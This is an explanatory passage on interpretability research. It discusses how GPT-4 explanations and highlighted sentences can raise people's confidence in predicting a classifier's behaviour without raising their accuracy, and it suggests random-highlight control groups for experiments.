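Readable explanations can increase people's confidence without improving their understanding. In Hong and Roth's study of 28 volunteers, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after people saw GPT-4's explanations, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, but it would still be unwarranted because accuracy barely improved.

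Some explanations made volunteers' individual predictions worse. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would also classify police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer. Volunteers who predicted well had usually found a rule in the explanation that also applied to the new question.

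Sentence highlights could create the same problem. Nearly every sentence in a film review expresses an opinion, so even a randomly chosen one can look like a good reason for the label. Random words are easier to recognise as suspicious. When LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup example, it exposed a defect in the data because the word has nothing to do with religion. If a whole sentence had been highlighted, other words that seemed relevant could have hidden the defect.

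A sentence score can mislead a reader even if it is correct. Suppose a review contains the sentence "The acting is wooden, so I give it 4/10", and the classifier relies only on the rating. Deleting the sentence changes the label, so its high score is correct and passes a deletion test. The reader may still conclude that the classifier recognises bad acting and will work on reviews without ratings.

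Reading explanations carefully doesn't necessarily keep people from being misled. The participants in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* examined explanations critically, but they tended to accept those that matched their own ideas about fake reviews. This habit makes people more likely to reject strange explanations, even accurate ones, and to believe wrong explanations that look sensible.

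Experiments can separate understanding from persuasion by including a group that sees randomly highlighted sentences, as Shen and colleagues did with random words. Participants should predict the classifier's label, including on reviews it misclassifies, and rate their confidence in each prediction. If random sentences raise confidence as much as the real explanation does, the increase is not evidence of the scores' quality.
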